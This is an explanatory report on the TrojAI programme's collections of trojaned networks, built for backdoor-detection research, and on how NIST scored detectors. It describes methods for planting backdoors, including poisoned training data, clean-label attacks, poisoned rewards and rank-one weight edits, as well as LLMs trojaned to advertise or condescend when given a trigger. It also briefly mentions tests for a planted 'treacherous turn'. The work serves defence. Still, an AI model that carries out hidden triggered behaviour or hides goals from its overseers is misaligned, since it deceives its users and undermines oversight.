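# Public collections of trojaned neural networks for backdoor detection research

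## What a trojaned network is, and why detection research needs thousands of them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, called weights, that a training process sets from examples. A trojaned network has an extra behaviour that somebody planted, which many researchers call a backdoor. The network works correctly on ordinary inputs but produces an output of the attacker's choosing when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Since 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has sponsored the publication of thousands of trojaned networks through its TrojAI programme, and the organisers of several academic competitions have added collections of their own. Researchers need these examples to learn how to recognise a trojan in a network whose history they do not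 know.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example of a trojaned network comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, credits it with the first attack of this kind on image classifiers. Gu and his co-authors started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, which a network had to sort into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Acting as the attacker, they copied some of the stop-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and relabeled the copies "speed limit". They kept the original photographs in the training set with their correct labels.

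The attacker then trains the network in the usual way. Training adjusts the weights to fit every label, including the false ones, and the yellow square distinguishes the mislabelled stop signs from the rest. The network therefore learns to classify stop signs correctly unless they carry a yellow square. Altering a training set to change what a network learns is called data poisoning, and it remains the most common way to plant a trojan.

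Gu and his co-authors repeated the exercise with a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as the trigger.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger that the network read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The middle column is the network's clean accuracy, its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The right-hand column is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the network does what the attacker chose. An attacker wants both to be high. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, who managed the TrojAI programme in its later years, estimated that some of its networks had an attack success rate of 90 to 95%.

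The attack was slightly easier to notice than the average accuracy suggests. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the clean network to 82.9% with the yellow-square trojan and 76.3% with the bomb trojan. A buyer who knew a clean network's accuracy on each class might have become suspicious, but most buyers don't have those figures. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the trojaned network labelled their photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger could work outside an edited image.

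They stated the attacker's aims as two conditions. Write F for the network that the attacker delivers and G for the one that honest training would have produced. Let V be the buyer's private set of test images and t the lowest accuracy that the buyer will accept. The attacker needs:

- accuracy of F on V ≥ t, although the attacker has never seen V;
- F(x) = l(x) ≠ G(x) for every input x that contains the trigger, where l(x) is the label the attacker has picked for x.

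A network with extra parts could easily meet both conditions. One part would classify signs, another would detect yellow squares, and a switch would choose between their answers. But the buyer usually specifies the network's structure, so the attacker has to encode all of this in the weights of an ordinary classifier. When Gu and colleagues compared the network's activity on signs with and without the trigger, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last stage that extracts visual features) that responded only to the trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot make this comparison.

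### What counts as a trojan

The target behaviour, meaning what the network does once the trigger appears, need not be one particular wrong answer. In another experiment on the same signs, the attacker only wanted errors, and accuracy on images with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. The attacker should be able to produce the trigger at will, and it should be rare in normal use so that it doesn't set off the trojan during testing and alert the user. A natural object can also be a trigger if it appears only when the attacker wants the network to fail. IARPA's programme web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues and treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

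This precision distinguishes a trojan from cruder data poisoning, which makes a network worse at everything, and explains why testing on ordinary data reveals so little. An attacker also needs little poisoned data. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded when only 10% of the training images carried the trigger, and Reese and colleagues cite later work that reached high success rates with 0.005%. Some attackers instead edit the weights of a trained network directly.

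Trojans can be hard to tell apart from weaknesses that nobody planted. A badly trained network may consistently confuse two classes. Any trained network also has adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, until the network gets them wrong. An attacker finds an adversarial example by searching a finished network for existing weaknesses, whereas a trojan is a weakness put there on purpose. A patch that makes a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs could be a trojan trigger or an adversarial example, and Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort were a problem throughout TrojAI.

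### The position of the buyer

Trojans are mainly a concern for people who use networks trained by others. Gu and colleagues described two such cases. In the first, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends its design to a contractor, who returns the trained weights. In the second, a user downloads a trained network from a public repository and retrains part of it for a new task (transfer learning).

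Retraining does not reliably remove a trojan. Gu and his colleagues took a trojaned network for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for an equivalent network trained without the trojan, but its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present. This effect was much weaker than that of the original attack. When they multiplied the incoming weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before handing the network over, accuracy fell further, to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it.

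The U.S. Army Research Office issued the *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for proposals, in partnership with IARPA. The sponsors assumed that a prospective user already has the complete network, with its structure, weights and source code, and perhaps a few valid inputs, but neither the training data nor any record of the training. They acknowledged that securing and cleaning the training data is the obvious defence, but thought it unrealistic for crowdsourced data sets of around a billion items. A buyer who gets a network from a vendor cannot do it at all.

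Research teams were therefore not allowed to use training logs, compare the network with a copy known to be clean, try every possible trigger, or leave the final judgement to a human. The sponsors wanted a software detector that takes in a whole network and returns the probability that it contains a trojan.

The danger in this threat model was, and still is, largely a future one. Reese and colleagues write that most publicly known cases are researchers' demonstrations or fairly simple attempts.

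### How to score a detector

The usual measure of a detector is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of trojaned networks that the detector catches against the share of clean networks that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a network varies. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

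For a small case the sum is easy to do by hand. Suppose a detector examines six networks and gives the three trojaned ones scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one. The trojaned network at 0.9 outranks all three clean ones, and so does the one at 0.7. The trojaned network at 0.4 outranks the clean ones at 0.3 and 0.2 and loses to the one at 0.6. That makes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 correct pairs out of nine, and a ROC-AUC of about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

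ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.89 if the detector halved all six. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely, and the research teams spent a good deal of effort adjusting their probabilities. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure for this reason.

A buyer, though, must accept or reject a single network, which requires a threshold. With a cut-off at 0.5, the detector in the example misses one trojaned network and rejects one clean one. ROC-AUC also ignores the proportion of trojaned networks, which affects how many alarms are false. Roughly half of the networks in TrojAI's collections contain trojans, but the call for proposals also envisaged test sets in which only 2% would. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would raise 18 correct alarms and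 98 false ones among 1,000 networks.

### Why each data point has to be trained

An image classifier can be trained on millions of collected pictures, but a trojan detector takes an entire network as input, so each data point requires a training run. *image-classification-jun2020*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), documents the first TrojAI round. Every folder in the data set holds one trained network, some sample images and a small file that records whether the network is trojaned. The public part contains 1,000 networks, all of which sort synthetic traffic signs into five classes with more than 99% accuracy. Half of them are meant to be trojaned.

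Even a thousand networks can include only a few dozen trojaned examples of each kind. The designers of that round wanted to know what makes a trojan hard to find, so they varied the network's architecture (three types), the trigger's size (two levels) and the share of poisoned images in the target class (about 10% or about 50%). That makes twelve combinations, with about forty networks for each if the 500 trojaned networks are spread evenly.

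The clean half of a collection is just as necessary. A detector developed only on trojaned networks may have learned to spot something else, such as poor training, and testing it on clean networks produced the same way is the only way to find out. Some detectors are themselves trained with machine learning, so they need one set of labelled networks to learn from and another, unseen set for testing.

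Early results suggested that a well-known detection method could work on fewer networks than its reputation implied. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, presented open-source tools for producing poisoned data sets and trojaned networks in bulk. They used the tools to make a large set of trojaned digit classifiers and ran Neural Cleanse on them, a defence that reconstructs a likely trigger for each class and looks for one that stands out. It detected anomalies in roughly 18% of cases. The networks were simple, and some had learned their trojans better than others, so the figure is weak evidence of how Neural Cleanse performs on larger models. But a researcher who tried the method on only a handful of these networks could easily have found a much higher or lower detection rate. A shared collection also lets rival groups test their methods on the same networks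 instead of each making its own.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA announced the project in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). It met interested research groups at a proposers' day on 26 February 2019 and issued the call for proposals on 2 May, with full proposals due on 25 July. The sponsors planned a two-year effort, with funding each year for eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, an archived version of the programme's page from 2020, names Jeffrey Alstott as programme manager. Reese later took over.

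Work began in 2020 with image classifiers. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme into a second phase, which covered detection in more domains and added the removal of trojans, or mitigation. The argument for mitigation was that owners often don't want to throw away a large, expensive network just because it contains a trojan. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) lists image processing, natural language, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning (training by reward) among the domains the teams had covered, with work on large language models under way. IARPA released the final report, dated 23 January 2026, although SIGNAL Media had reported while the test teams were finishing their work that it might never become public.

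Four organisations led the research teams, which IARPA calls performers: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. They worked with university groups, including Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and the University of California San Diego. The teams were to write detectors and, later, mitigation methods. The U.S. Army Research Office had told applicants that they would work as a single team, sharing code and meeting weekly, and would not compete with one another, although their results appeared on a public leaderboard.

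A separate group made the networks and ran the tests. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described TrojAI in its first year as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to develop reference data sets and run a challenge on networks that the entrants could not see. NIST operated the leaderboard and the test machines. The Johns Hopkins laboratory, where Ashcraft and Fendley worked, contributed software and trojaned networks. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories were also test partners. These teams trained the 19,264 networks in TrojAI's collections.

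## How the TrojAI models were built and selected

The test teams had to make many of these networks and know exactly what each one contained. They poisoned part of a training set and trained a network on it, as Gu and colleagues had done with the stop signs. They also planned how the trojans would vary and set checks that each finished network had to pass.

### One traffic-sign classifier from design to release

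Each trojaned network in the first round started from one of twelve planned combinations of architecture, trigger size and share of training data poisoned. NIST used three architectures, ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, all widely used for image classification.

The builders then made the training images by pasting signs from a set of 600 synthetic traffic signs onto road scenes. Their software rotated each sign by up to 30 degrees, enlarged or shrank it by up to 10%, changed the viewing angle, varied the sign's position in the scene and added noise, rain or fog. A network trained on these images has to recognise the sign itself, because the background and the weather don't predict the label.

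For the trojaned networks only, the builders next made a trigger, a polygon with three to twelve sides in a single random colour, and placed it on the sign. It covered about 6% of the sign in some networks and about 20% in others. They labelled the signs that carried it as the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the network to choose. At the higher of the two poisoning levels, about half of the images with the target label carried the trigger.

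Each network was trained from random weights and had to classify more than 99% of ordinary images correctly. NIST's description of the round gives no minimum attack success rate. Because of a bug in the software that embedded the triggers, some networks labelled as trojaned had been trained without triggers. NIST's documentation lists four of these in the public set and two in the test set, but an earlier NIST notice to entrants gave a total of four. Checking each network's attack success rate would probably have caught them.

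NIST plotted the detectors' errors against the three planned factors (architecture, trigger size and poisoned share) and found no strong correlation with any of them. The planned factors in the second round were therefore the number of classes, the type of trigger and the number of classes under attack (one, two or all of them). For this round, NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists more than 20 architectures, between 5 and 25 classes of sign, and poisoned shares from 1% to 50%.

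### The software for planting trojans

Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley's open-source TrojAI software automates this sequence with two sets of Python tools, datagen and modelgen. Datagen inserts triggers into clean examples, changes the labels and records which examples it has poisoned. Modelgen trains networks on the resulting data and measures their performance on inputs with and without the trigger. A researcher can specify a hundred combinations of trigger, share of poisoned examples and training settings, and the software will produce a network for each. Every network in the second round comes with a configuration file that records its datagen and modelgen settings.

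Planting a trojan doesn't always work. Karra and colleagues found in trials on handwritten digits that the type of trigger, the share of poisoned data and the batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update) all affected whether the trojan worked. Builders who need reliable trojans therefore have to train more networks than they will use.

### False alarms and training for robustness

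A trojaned network is a useful test case only if it differs from a clean one in the right way. Many detectors search for an input change that makes the network switch its answer. In a clean network, this search can find a confusion between two classes or an adversarial example. Some adversarial changes, called universal perturbations, fool a network on many different images, so their effect looks very much like a trigger's.

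Reese and colleagues write that the high accuracy requirement reduced the number of ordinary mistakes a detector could confuse with a trojan. They say the builders also tried to make the networks resistant to adversarial examples, so that a trigger would stand out more clearly from the weaknesses every network has.

The second precaution became standard after trouble in the second round. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), a notice to entrants, explained that the programme was moving straight to a new round partly because of concerns about false positives in the Round 2 data. The new networks followed the same design, but with adversarial training. This method alters each training image to make the network's error as large as possible, within a limit, and then trains the network to give the correct answer anyway. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

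max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), taken over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the image, y its correct label, f the network, L the loss (a measure of error) and ε the largest change allowed.

Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so the builders used two approximations. Projected gradient descent takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond the limit. Each step requires another pass through the network, which makes the method slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, proposed a faster method that takes a single step from a random starting point. NIST varied the settings of both methods across the round to see how they affected detection. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* lists the same accuracy requirement, above 99%, for the 1,008 public networks. The public record of the fourth round's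 training set, also titled NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, describes its networks as adversarially trained too.

Adversarial training did not eliminate the false alarms, so the research teams still had to write filters to remove them. One likely reason is that this training usually limits how far each pixel may change. It offers less protection against a small, bright patch, the form many triggers take. Clean networks also learn trigger-like weaknesses on their own, which researchers call natural trojans.

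### Triggers with conditions attached

The early triggers were easy to describe, and the builders made them subtler in later rounds. The second round introduced five Instagram-style photo filters as triggers. These filters alter the whole image, so they defeat detectors that look for a compact patch.

*Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced networks with several triggers and triggers that worked only under certain conditions. A trigger might work only on one class of sign, only in one part of the sign, or only in one colour. To teach a network the class condition, the builders also pasted the polygon trigger onto signs of other classes and kept their correct labels. Without these examples, the network could learn that a polygon always means the target class.

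The builders put at most four triggers in one network because each additional trigger increased the risk of unintended misclassification, which would have made the false-alarm problem worse.

Object detection, in which a network draws a labelled box around each object in an image, allowed more target behaviours. A trigger could delete, add, move or relabel a box. In one example, a patch on a single zebra makes the network miss that zebra but still detect the rest of the herd.

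### From images to language

The method carries over to text with little change, since a trigger can be a word or short phrase inserted into the input. One question-answering network had the trigger "playfully" and gave that word as its answer whenever it appeared in the passage. Random words make a precise trigger but look odd to a human reader. A common phrase is less conspicuous, but ordinary users may set off the trojan by accident.

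Large language models caused a new problem. For *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the builders fine-tuned models (continued training existing models on new data) until they had firmly learned to give fixed responses to fixed trigger phrases. Because language models learn to predict the next word, they also learned the triggers themselves. Given "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger phrase. Reese and colleagues say this made the trojans very easy to detect.

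The builders then moved to target behaviours that changed the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. They took an existing data set of instructions and responses, used an open-source Llama model to add poisoned responses, and fine-tuned on both the original and the poisoned versions. One trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a made-up product related to the question. Some of its advertisements did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model had learned the general behaviour rather than memorised the text. Other models gave condescending answers when the prompt contained a trigger such as "thick" or "seriously".

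The triggers remained specific words or phrases. TrojAI never built a text equivalent of the photo filters, such as a writing style used as a trigger.

### Poisoning the reward

The builders trojaned the reinforcement learning agents by changing the reward, because reinforcement learning has no labelled examples to poison. An agent instead acts in a simulated environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its weights to increase its total reward.

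Their simplest environment, LavaWorld, is a grid with a line of lava across it and one safe crossing. An agent that reaches the goal at step t, out of at most T steps, earns

R = 1 − 0.9 × t/T,

and an agent that falls into the lava earns nothing. Reaching the goal after 20 of 100 steps is therefore worth 0.82, and a slower route is worth less. In the poisoned version of the environment, the agent earned a positive reward for entering the lava and none for reaching the goal. The signal that this version was in force was a change to the agent's view, a 7 × 7 patch of the grid encoded as numbers, which the builders multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. They mixed normal and poisoned episodes during training, and found that each combination of environment and trojan had its own best ratio of the two.

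An attacker in the real world can rarely alter the signal between a robot's camera and its network, so a later environment made the trigger part of the scene. It scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger. Such a cross can form by chance, though it rarely does, so the builders only had to change the reward. In Colorful Memory, another environment, the trigger was a pattern of wall colours, and the agent had to remember whether it had seen the pattern when it later chose between two corridors. The most realistic environment simulated a wheeled vehicle that drove to a target among wandering cubes. The trigger was cubes flanking or tailing the vehicle, which made it head for an obstacle instead.

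The test teams also looked for a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an agent hiding a harmful goal until its human overseers can no longer stop it. No agent learned this behaviour on its own in the simple environments they built to reward it. The teams could plant something similar by poisoning the training, which shows that a network can have such a behaviour but not how likely it is to arise naturally.

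### Malware detectors and valid files

A trigger for a cybersecurity model is useless if it breaks the file that carries it. The builders faced this problem in the PDF round, where they trained small networks of two to seven layers to separate malicious from harmless PDF files, using 10,982 malicious and 9,000 harmless files. They represented each file with 135 numbers, such as its page count and the number of JavaScript objects in it.

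The builders first analysed a clean network to find the features that most influenced its decisions. The trigger was a combination of 3 to 30 of these features, set to values that were either very common or very rare in the data. They added the trigger to some of the harmless files and left the labels unchanged. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the poisoned files are still labelled correctly. A network trained on these files learns to associate the trigger with harmless files, and an attacker can then add it to malware. The builders discarded any poisoned example they could not turn back into a valid PDF.

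They applied similar rules to Android apps and network traffic. In the apps, they altered only the hardware components and permissions listed in the manifest file. In the traffic, they altered only the contents of data packets, not the headers. They released the traffic round a second time after randomising the network addresses, since the first set of models might have learned to recognise particular machines instead of malicious behaviour.

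Before settling on a design for the Android round, the builders also tested how hard it would be. An existing detection method that uses the network's gradients reached a ROC-AUC of 0.87 across their candidate attacks, but only 0.62 against one that chose its trigger features by a different procedure.

### Editing weights and adding parts

An attacker doesn't have to retrain a network to give it a trojan. Reese and colleagues describe Rank-One Model Editing, a technique that changes individual facts in a language model by altering a single layer. The layer is a matrix of weights W that turns an input vector k into an output Wk. To make it return a different output v for that input, the simplest edit is

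W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, and any input at right angles to k produces the same output as before. The published method uses a weighted form of this formula to better protect the model's other knowledge. BadEdit, which adapted the technique to plant trojans, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. It often reached attack success rates near 100% on models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters. Grimes and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon's test team, extended the approach so that the trigger could be a topic, such as computer science, instead of a fixed phrase.

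These edits take far fewer resources than fine-tuning, but the TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues describe used poisoned data or rewards instead. A trojan inserted by editing weights directly may leave different traces, so a detector that works on the TrojAI collections may not catch it.

TrojAI left out trojans that depend on extra parts in the network's structure, because a buyer can compare the structure with the published design and ask the seller to justify any difference. A buyer can't check millions of weights this way.

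### Why the starting point matters

The builders trained networks from scratch whenever feasible. They began using public pre-trained models for object detection, and they fine-tuned existing models for every language-model round.

Whether models are fine-tuned from the same public model or trained from different random weights affects how easy the trojans are to find. Suppose a weight in a public model is 0.500. After fine-tuning, it is 0.503 and 0.498 in two clean copies and 0.560 in an attacker's copy. Subtracting the original value gives changes of 0.003, −0.002 and 0.060, so the attacker's copy stands out. If the three networks had been trained from different random weights, the values in that position might be 0.5, −1.1 and 0.2. These much larger differences, which are unrelated to the trojan, would hide the change it caused. The order of the neurons in a layer is also arbitrary, so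 weights in the same position in two networks may not have the same function.

Reese and colleagues describe this in terms of the loss landscape, the surface that gives a network's error for every possible setting of its weights. Fine-tuned copies of one model stay in the same valley, whereas networks trained from scratch settle in different ones. The programme wanted the harder problem of detecting trojans in networks trained from scratch, which it also regarded as more realistic. Its realism is debatable, because Reese and colleagues also describe an attacker who downloads a public model from Hugging Face (the main website for sharing AI models), plants a trojan by fine-tuning and uploads the result under a similar name. A defender who recognises the original model can subtract its weights from those of the altered copy.

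The original rules did not let the research teams compare a network with a copy known to be clean. This had changed somewhat by 2024, when NIST named the public model that the builders of *llm-pretrain-apr2024* started from, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and referred entrants to Hugging Face for examples of clean models.

### Which networks passed

The release criteria differed between rounds. In the August 2023 question-answering round, a trojaned network needed an F1 score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and on questions with the trigger, where the expected answer was the attacker's. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the expected ones. Many candidates failed only the trigger requirement. Their trigger scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, and none was above 0.6, so trojans in this round usually either worked well or hardly worked at all.

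Models in *llm-pretrain-apr2024* had to have an attack success rate above 0.95 for every trigger they contained and score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25. The MMLU requirement was meant to exclude models that the poisoning had damaged.

NIST trained 209 models for this round. It varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the share of poisoned data (1% or 2%). It also varied whether fine-tuning changed all the weights or used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. These settings allow 160 combinations, not counting the choice of trigger and response.

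The inventory by Reese and colleagues lists 24 models in the round, 12 for training and 12 for testing. NIST's documentation lists the same 12 test models but only two training models, both trojaned, for a total of 14. If 24 is correct, then 185 of the 209 models were left out.

Reese and colleagues do not break down why the 185 models went unused, and some may have been surplus rather than failed trojans. They do mention 12 models that kept their general knowledge, with MMLU scores above 0.38, but whose triggers all fell short of the 0.95 threshold.

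Across the programme, the unused models outnumber the official ones. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 "leftovers" from ten rounds, totalling 1,232.3 GB. The true number is higher because the ten rounds exclude the language-model round above. More than half of the leftovers, 15,464, come from a March 2021 round on sentiment classification (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). That round contributed 2,664 networks to the official collection.

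NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the public record of these models, explains that some were extras and others had failed the requirements for accuracy or attack success. NIST warns that they may be poorly trained and advises users to check the information that accompanies each one. The models are still useful because some contain trojans that work only some of the time. The release criteria make such trojans rare in the official collections, but an attacker with many chances to show a network the trigger might be content with one. The test teams later ran detectors on some of the leftover models.

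### The inventory and the cost of scale

The official collection comprises 27 rounds. The table groups the counts that Reese and colleagues give for each round by domain.

| Domain | Rounds | Networks | Storage (GB) | Average size per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks before large language models | 6 | 6,882 | 1,087.5 | 158 MB |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042.3 | 154 MB |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 44.5 | 17 MB |
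| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61.2 | 32 MB |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 207.6 | 226 MB |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815.4 | 4.2 GB |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 | 3,258.6 | 169 MB |

The figures include the networks NIST held back for testing, so they are larger than the number researchers could download when a round opened.

The three language-model rounds account for 1% of the networks but 25% of the storage. All 360 PDF classifiers together take up 61 MB, less than half the size of an average image classifier. Models in *llm-pretrain-apr2024* average 12.7 GB each, roughly 75,000 times the size of one PDF classifier.

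This limited what the builders could test. The first image round had about forty trojaned networks for each combination of factors. In the language-model round, six of the test models were trojaned, and half of the round's models were trained with LoRA adapters and the rest with full fine-tuning. Six examples are too few to separate the effect of the fine-tuning method from the effects of the trigger, the response or the training settings. A public set of 1,000 language models of that size, matching the first round, would have needed about 12.7 terabytes, nearly four times the storage of the whole official collection.

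## How detectors were tested on models their authors could not see

Research teams developed their detectors on the public networks, but a fair test needed networks they had never examined. NIST therefore kept part of each collection hidden while a round was open. The teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on the hidden networks and published the scores.

### From upload to score

A team first registered with NIST and named a contact at its institution for NIST to call if the team's software behaved strangely. It developed a detector on the public networks and packed it into a Singularity container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. According to *Submission*, NIST's instructions for entrants, the team then uploaded the container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST's account, which NIST's server checked every few minutes for new containers to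 queue.

When a container's turn came, the server copied it into a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) that had no network connection, then ran the detector once on each hidden neural network. In the first four rounds, the detector received the network, a few example images of each class and some empty disk space. It had to write one number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the network was trojaned. If it ran out of time or wrote something unreadable, NIST entered 0.5 for that network.

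NIST's *System Architecture* gives detectors 36 hours to process the whole hidden set. *Round 3 is Now Live!* announced the increase from 24 hours, but the test set had doubled from 144 networks to 288, so the average time for each network fell from 10 minutes to 7.5. The reduction mattered most for detectors that search for a trigger, which need far more computation than those that only examine the weights. NIST also ran a debugging queue with a 30-minute limit and a few public networks, only two in the first round.

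From the ninth round, a container also needed a mode for relearning its settings from a new set of labelled networks. NIST hoped that detectors would eventually configure themselves this way, so that users would only have to supply examples of the models to be checked.

### Why there was no take-home test

NIST ran the detectors itself instead of sending the teams the hidden networks and asking for their answers. Sending the networks would have been much simpler, but Reese and colleagues explain that a team could then have stepped in by hand, or even solved the problem by human inspection, which the programme's rules forbade. For the same reason, NIST suppressed everything a detector printed during the official run, since a container could otherwise have copied hidden data into its log.

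Testing on hidden models took the teams extra engineering work. Researchers can often restart their own code when it fails, but a submitted detector had to process hundreds of unfamiliar networks unattended. If it failed to start on NIST's machines, the team had to rebuild the container, upload it, wait up to ten minutes for the server to find it, and then wait for the next update to see any error. NIST provided a template and let teams run less polished containers on the same hidden networks, but only containers that met its software standard counted towards the official results.

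NIST faced the difficulty of running outsiders' code on government computers. Its security policy forbade incoming connections, so its server had to fetch every submission itself. Each container ran in a separate virtual machine with its own graphics processor so that entries could not interfere with one another. The first test machine had six of these processors, four for official runs and two for debugging.

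### Training, test and holdout networks

A team that cannot see the test networks can still learn about them from its scores by changing one setting, resubmitting, and keeping the change if the score improves. Reese and colleagues compare this to doing gradient ascent by hand, making the step-by-step improvements that a training algorithm makes automatically. NIST limited each team to about one submission every 12 hours, which still allowed some 60 attempts in a month.

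NIST divided most collections into three parts. The first round had 1,000 public networks, 100 hidden test networks for the leaderboard, and 100 hidden holdout networks, on which NIST ran only selected detectors. A detector that did much better on the test set than on the holdout set had probably been tuned to the test set. At first, NIST made this comparison at the end of a round. Later, when it kept all the rounds open, it did so whenever it saw a need.

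The training sets shrank over time. An April 2021 round on sentiment classification had 48 training networks and 480 in each of the hidden sets. A language-model round in October 2024 had 11 training models and 136 test models. In some later rounds, teams got one clean model and one trojaned one. The organisers wanted methods that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples, which is closer to the situation of someone buying a model. The smaller sets put detectors that learn from labelled networks at a disadvantage. The language-model rounds also had no holdout set, so they lacked the safeguard against repeated submissions.

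### The price of a confident mistake

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better. For N networks it is

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the detector's probability that network i is trojaned, and yᵢ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Only one of the two terms counts for any network, so the loss on each network is minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the truth. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

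Suppose a detector estimates the probability that each of ten trojaned and ten clean networks is trojaned. It assigns 0.95 to every trojaned network and 0.05 to nine of the clean ones, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.051 each. It assigns 0.999 to the last clean network, for a loss of 6.908. The average loss is 0.394, and that one network accounts for 88% of the total. If the detector had assigned it 0.99 instead, its loss would have been 4.605 and the average 0.279.

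To "beat" the first round, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465, about half the loss from always answering 0.5. The detector in the example would have failed with 0.999 and passed with 0.99. In both cases it is wrong about the same network and ranks all twenty in the same order, so its ROC-AUC is 0.90. A detector that gave a clean network a probability of exactly 1 of being trojaned would have an infinite loss, so teams learned to clip their answers to keep them slightly away from 0 and 1.

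The two mislabelled networks in the first round's test set show the same weakness. If NIST scored them as trojaned, a detector that correctly gave each a 0.01 probability of being trojaned would have added 0.092 to its average loss, more than a quarter of the maximum allowed.

### The first round

On 3 August 2020, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced that teams had met the first round's target. Five containers from four teams had scored below 0.3465 on the test set, and NIST then ran them on the holdout networks.

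| Team | Cross-entropy on holdout networks | 95% confidence interval | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 | ± 0.098 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch (second container) | 0.233 | ± 0.083 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | ± 0.117 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | ± 0.123 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | ± 0.127 | 0.895 |

Three containers, from two of the teams, stayed below the threshold on the holdout networks. NIST concluded that the entrants had not collectively overfitted to the test set. That is a generous reading, since the other two teams had met the threshold on the test networks but missed it on the holdout networks.

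The holdout set was also too small to establish which detectors had a true loss below the threshold. The announcement gives each confidence interval as a single number, which the table treats as a margin on either side of the loss. On that reading, only IceTorch's two containers were clearly below the threshold. Perspecta's true loss could have been above it, and the true losses of trojaicy and Cassandra-XF could have been below it.

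All five containers nevertheless ranked the networks well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89 or more.

### Why ROC-AUC took over

The gap between how well detectors ranked models and how accurate their probabilities were widened in the second round. A detector from Indiana University reached a ROC-AUC of 0.71 with a cross-entropy of 6.19, nearly nine times the loss from answering 0.5 for every model. Reese and colleagues write that many early detectors would usually have been right if a probability of 0.5 or more had counted as "trojaned".

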